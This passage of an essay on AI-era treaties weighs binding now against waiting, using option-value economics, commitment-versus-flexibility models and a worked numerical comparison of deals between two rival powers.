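Rivals can also exploit open-mindedness. If a normal rival predicts that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy rivals, he will drive straight to make her think of them, and she will get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always follow the best original plan and always avoid this kind of exploitation. They think following the best plan matters more. When a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, they replied that Alice loses no expected value in the relevant sense. That is right if her new probabilities are sensible. But a treaty partner could still choose which new considerations to raise, and when, to influence the other side's commitments.

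An open-minded agent may even decide to close its mind. Macé and colleagues suggest that it might fear acquiring preferences it doesn't now endorse, as the young Russian did, or that rivals might take a fixed plan more seriously because they find it easier to predict.

The researcher Martín Soto doubts that anyone can escape the trade-off between learning and resisting influence. Learning helps an agent act well, but others can influence an agent that responds to what it learns by choosing what to show it. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned. In Soto's view, open-minded updatelessness only helps an agent find partial commitments that seem good from its present standpoint. Other researchers hope for more, and some of them deny that a properly updateless agent has any reason to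 fear information.

Soto does think agents might learn which kinds of discovery are usually safe to act on. For example, North and East could agree to reopen their treaty if they learn more about what animals feel, but not if they learn more about how much either side would give up to avoid a war.

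## When is it better to bind now, to wait, or to bind for a limited time?

Rivals who sign early may make a moral mistake permanent, but they may lose the deal if they wait. Economists have a standard way to value waiting, which they developed for decisions about wild land.

### What an open option is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop wilderness if development is irreversible and its future benefits are uncertain. Fisher reduced the argument to two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). Suppose that building in a valley brings 1 unit in the first period and then, with equal chances, a gain of 6 or a loss of 4 in the second. Leaving the valley wild brings nothing. Building at once is worth 1 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. An owner who waits learns the second-period outcome before deciding and builds only if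 it is a gain, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3.

Analysts often replace the uncertain benefit with its average, a mistake Fisher admits making. The average here is 1, so waiting seems worth only 1 and the owner builds at once. The missing 2 units are the option value of waiting. This value doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, and it would be zero if the owner learned nothing while waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who rely on averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

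An irreversible decision can still be right. If building brought 3 units in the first period instead of 1, building at once would be worth 4, more than waiting. Waiting can also be irreversible. If there is a one in three chance that the owner's permit lapses in the meantime, waiting is worth only 2, the same as building at once in the original example. Rivals considering an early deal face a similar choice, because both signing and waiting can permanently close off an option.

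It also matters whether people have to act in order to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development. But biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Moral learning is mostly like studying the plants, since North and East can study animal minds and debate ethics without signing anything. However, they have to use an AI enforcer to find out whether it works, which is a reason to try it on a small deal first.

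*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for companies adopting AI. When a company expects AI to improve quickly, it has more reason to adopt AI eventually but may have less reason to deploy it fully today. The reason to deploy today is most likely to weaken when a system installed now could make little use of later improvements. A treaty that can't be updated with new moral knowledge has the same defect. But a company that learns a lot from full use may still do best to deploy fully at once.

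Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their results for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. Rivals can also choose how much to pledge, and later economists found that the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution when the amount is a choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the real exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice.

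### How much freedom to leave

Rivals can also sign early and leave themselves some freedom. People who save for retirement have a similar problem, because they may later really need the money or may just be tempted to spend it. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out which choices such a person should leave open.

Suppose someone has 100 units to spend over two years. Let θ be the importance of spending this year relative to next year. They don't know θ yet, but it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With logarithmic utility, they should spend 100 × θ/(θ + 1) this year. But when the time comes, they will be tempted to give next year only 80 per cent of its proper weight, and will spend 100 × θ/(θ + 0.8). If θ turns out to be 1.5, they should spend 60 this year but will spend about 65.

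The best rule in this example lets them spend freely up to about 56 and makes them save the rest. Since 56 is less than 60, the rule sometimes stops them from meeting a real need, but it prevents enough overspending to be worth it. If they gave next year only 60 per cent of its proper weight, the limit would fall to about 52.

Amador and colleagues proved that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving if there is a limit to how great a real need can be. Nobody loses by ruling out spending that even the greatest need couldn't justify. Whether the person needs any other restriction depends on how likely different needs are. Write *f*(θ) for the probability density of θ, and β for the weight that the tempted person gives next year (0.8 in the example). A simple minimum is best if and only if, for needs below the point where the minimum applies,

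θ*f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

With β at 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, so the density of the need may fall by at most about 6 per cent when the need rises by 1 per cent. If it falls more steeply, the person can do better with a more complicated rule, such as one that also forbids some intermediate amounts.

The same mathematics applies to constitutions that cap public spending. A government knows more than its citizens about what public services are worth, but it may also want to spend too much. Governments bound by a treaty may likewise learn something about morality and may also want more for themselves, which suggests letting them adjust the terms within firm limits.

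The result depends on conditions that a treaty might not meet. It assumes that only the person concerned can observe the need. If outsiders could verify the need, the rule could depend on it directly. An arbiter tries to make this possible by testing whether a claimed moral discovery is sincere. The model also excludes payments, so it doesn't cover fees for reopening an agreement.

The biggest difficulty in applying this model to moral questions is that it assumes a limit on real needs. Without that limit, the best rule can change completely. For one family of distributions, the best rule allows no freedom when very great needs are rare enough, and complete freedom when they are more common. Drafters who have no idea how far moral discoveries might take them can't tell from the model whether to limit freedom at all.

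### A worked comparison

An illustrative model can express the loss from waiting and the loss from moral error in the same units. In the race between North and East, a deal at even odds yields a surplus of 9,800 units. If they wait until one of them is a 90 per cent favourite, the surplus falls to 6,016. In the model, there is a 50 per cent chance that their present values contain a serious error, an agreement that locks in the error loses 90 per cent of its value, and waiting gives them time to correct every moral error.

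An irrevocable deal is then worth 9,800 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5,390, less than the 6,016 from waiting. If they instead sign a revisable deal that corrects four errors in five, the chance of a lasting error falls to 10 per cent. This deal has an 80 per cent chance of holding and is worth nothing if it collapses, so its value is 0.8 × 9,800 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 7,134. It beats waiting as long as its chance of holding is above roughly 67 per cent.

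| | Error costs 90 per cent | Error costs 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable deal now | 5,390 | 7,350 |
| Wait, then sign | 6,016 | 6,016 |
| Revisable deal now | 7,134 | 7,448 |

If an error causes a loss of only 50 per cent, the irrevocable deal is also better than waiting. The revisable deal is still slightly better than the irrevocable one, but it would become worse if its chance of holding dropped below 79 per cent. In general, irrevocable binding is better than waiting when the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it causes is less than about 39 per cent.

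Errors may do much less damage under a share agreement, because each owner can correct most of them alone. If the loss is 10 per cent, an irrevocable deal is worth 9,310 and a revisable one only 7,762. Rivals would then gain little from a right to revise the terms and lose a lot if that right made the deal less likely to hold.

A temporary deal can do well if it keeps the two sides balanced. Suppose North and East sign for 20 years, the deal has an 80 per cent chance of lasting that long, and they correct every error before they negotiate permanent terms. Leaving aside what they gain during the term, the deal is worth 0.8 × 9,800 = 7,840 if the odds between them are still even when it ends, and 4,813 if one side has become a 90 per cent favourite. The temporary deal beats waiting only if there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the odds will still be even. To beat the revisable deal when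 the loss from errors is 90 per cent, that chance must be at least 77 per cent.

### What nobody knows

All these inputs are guesses. The surplus figures depend on how much rivals dislike risk. There are good reasons to expect moral error, but we can't use them to calculate the probability that a particular treaty contains one. The harm from such an error depends on whether a flawed future could still be nearly as good as the best one, which philosophers dispute. Nobody has built the kind of enforcer these deals need, so there is no record of how often enforcement succeeds or how many errors a revision clause corrects.

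The assumption that waiting corrects every error is generous, because AI might speed up weapons research and persuasion more than moral reasoning. If waiting corrected only half the errors, and each remaining error removed 90 per cent of the value, waiting would be worth about 4,660, less than even the irrevocable deal. It would have to correct about 77 per cent of the errors to match that deal.

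The comparison is unfair to waiting in another respect, because it counts only the surplus over racing. If both sides are sure to sign later, waiting lowers the total value of the deal by only about 8 per cent, as shown earlier, from 10,000 to about 9,170 before any loss from error. If an error removes 90 per cent of the deal's value, the revisable deal is worth 7,280, so waiting is better. Waiting loses this advantage only if the chance that the delay ends without a deal is more than about 21 per cent.

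The model also leaves out some downsides of signing. It treats the chance that a deal holds and the share of errors it corrects as independent, but a clause that makes correction easier may also make the deal easier to break. A collapse might lead to war, which would be worse than the value of zero assigned to it here. The model also leaves out effects on everyone outside the deal, including the people and animals who might suffer most from an error. Finally, it averages good and bad results as if the parties didn't mind risk, although the deal creates a surplus only because they want to avoid it.

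### What should people do now?

Forethought's 2026 essay on post-AGI agreements favours allowing some early deals, starting with the most promising and adding others gradually. Forethought considers deals between great powers the best but also the hardest to achieve. Among private deals, it regards those that stake resources people already own as fairly safe, and those that pledge large shares of future income or political influence as riskier. It also favours power-sharing for a reason the model omits, which is that two powers with different values would leave room for comparison and moral trade, while a single ruler could impose one set of mistakes on everybody.

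In the model, Forethought's position depends on waiting having serious downsides, on safeguards such as the cap on pledges limiting the harm from errors, and on a good chance that deals will hold. Forethought is more hopeful than not that great-power deals can be enforced, but accepts that leaders may find the best mechanisms too strange or untested to use.

MacAskill gives more weight to moral error. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he favours temporary arrangements for space resources and AI rights. He also wants to delay resource extraction and large-scale settlement in space. Restrictions could take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. He doesn't recommend simply waiting on AI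 rights, because welfare rights and payment for AI systems could, he suggests, help to slow the intelligence explosion.

MacAskill's position assumes that present values are likely to contain costly errors and that a delay will reveal many of them. Neither side can be allowed to pull ahead during the delay, which is one reason to slow the intelligence explosion. If North and East could correct every error by the time one of them was only a 70 per cent favourite, waiting would yield 9,353 in the model instead of 6,016, and would beat both early deals in the table. MacAskill thinks most leaders would want to avoid an economy that doubles every six months, and that each country would probably notice if the other sped up. But he also suggests that China might let the United States go first in return for a credible promise to share power, which would itself be an early deal about shares.

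*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries bind themselves now to wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Countries could adopt the agreement in stages. It would have to restrict some research as well as computing power, because developers could otherwise keep making progress through better algorithms. It would also have to apply everywhere, since a superintelligence built in any country could threaten the rest. The proposal acknowledges that secret facilities, or new methods that need much less computing power, could undermine the agreement. In the model, a pause of this kind would make waiting more valuable by keeping the odds from shifting, but only if the pause held.

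Some sceptics don't expect treaties about space or AI to hold once they become a burden to keep. In the model, this means an early revisable deal has less than a 67 per cent chance of holding. Others think signing treaties now would be unwise because much more capable AI could help people write better ones. They assume that waiting corrects far more errors than a revision clause could, and that people will still be able to reach an agreement afterwards.

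Doubts about enforcement also weaken the case for waiting, because a treaty signed later has to hold too. In the worked comparison, the later treaty was certain to hold. If it has the same 80 per cent chance of holding as the revisable deal, waiting is worth only 4,813. Engineers may have tested the enforcer more thoroughly by then, but it will also have to restrain a side that is closer to winning.
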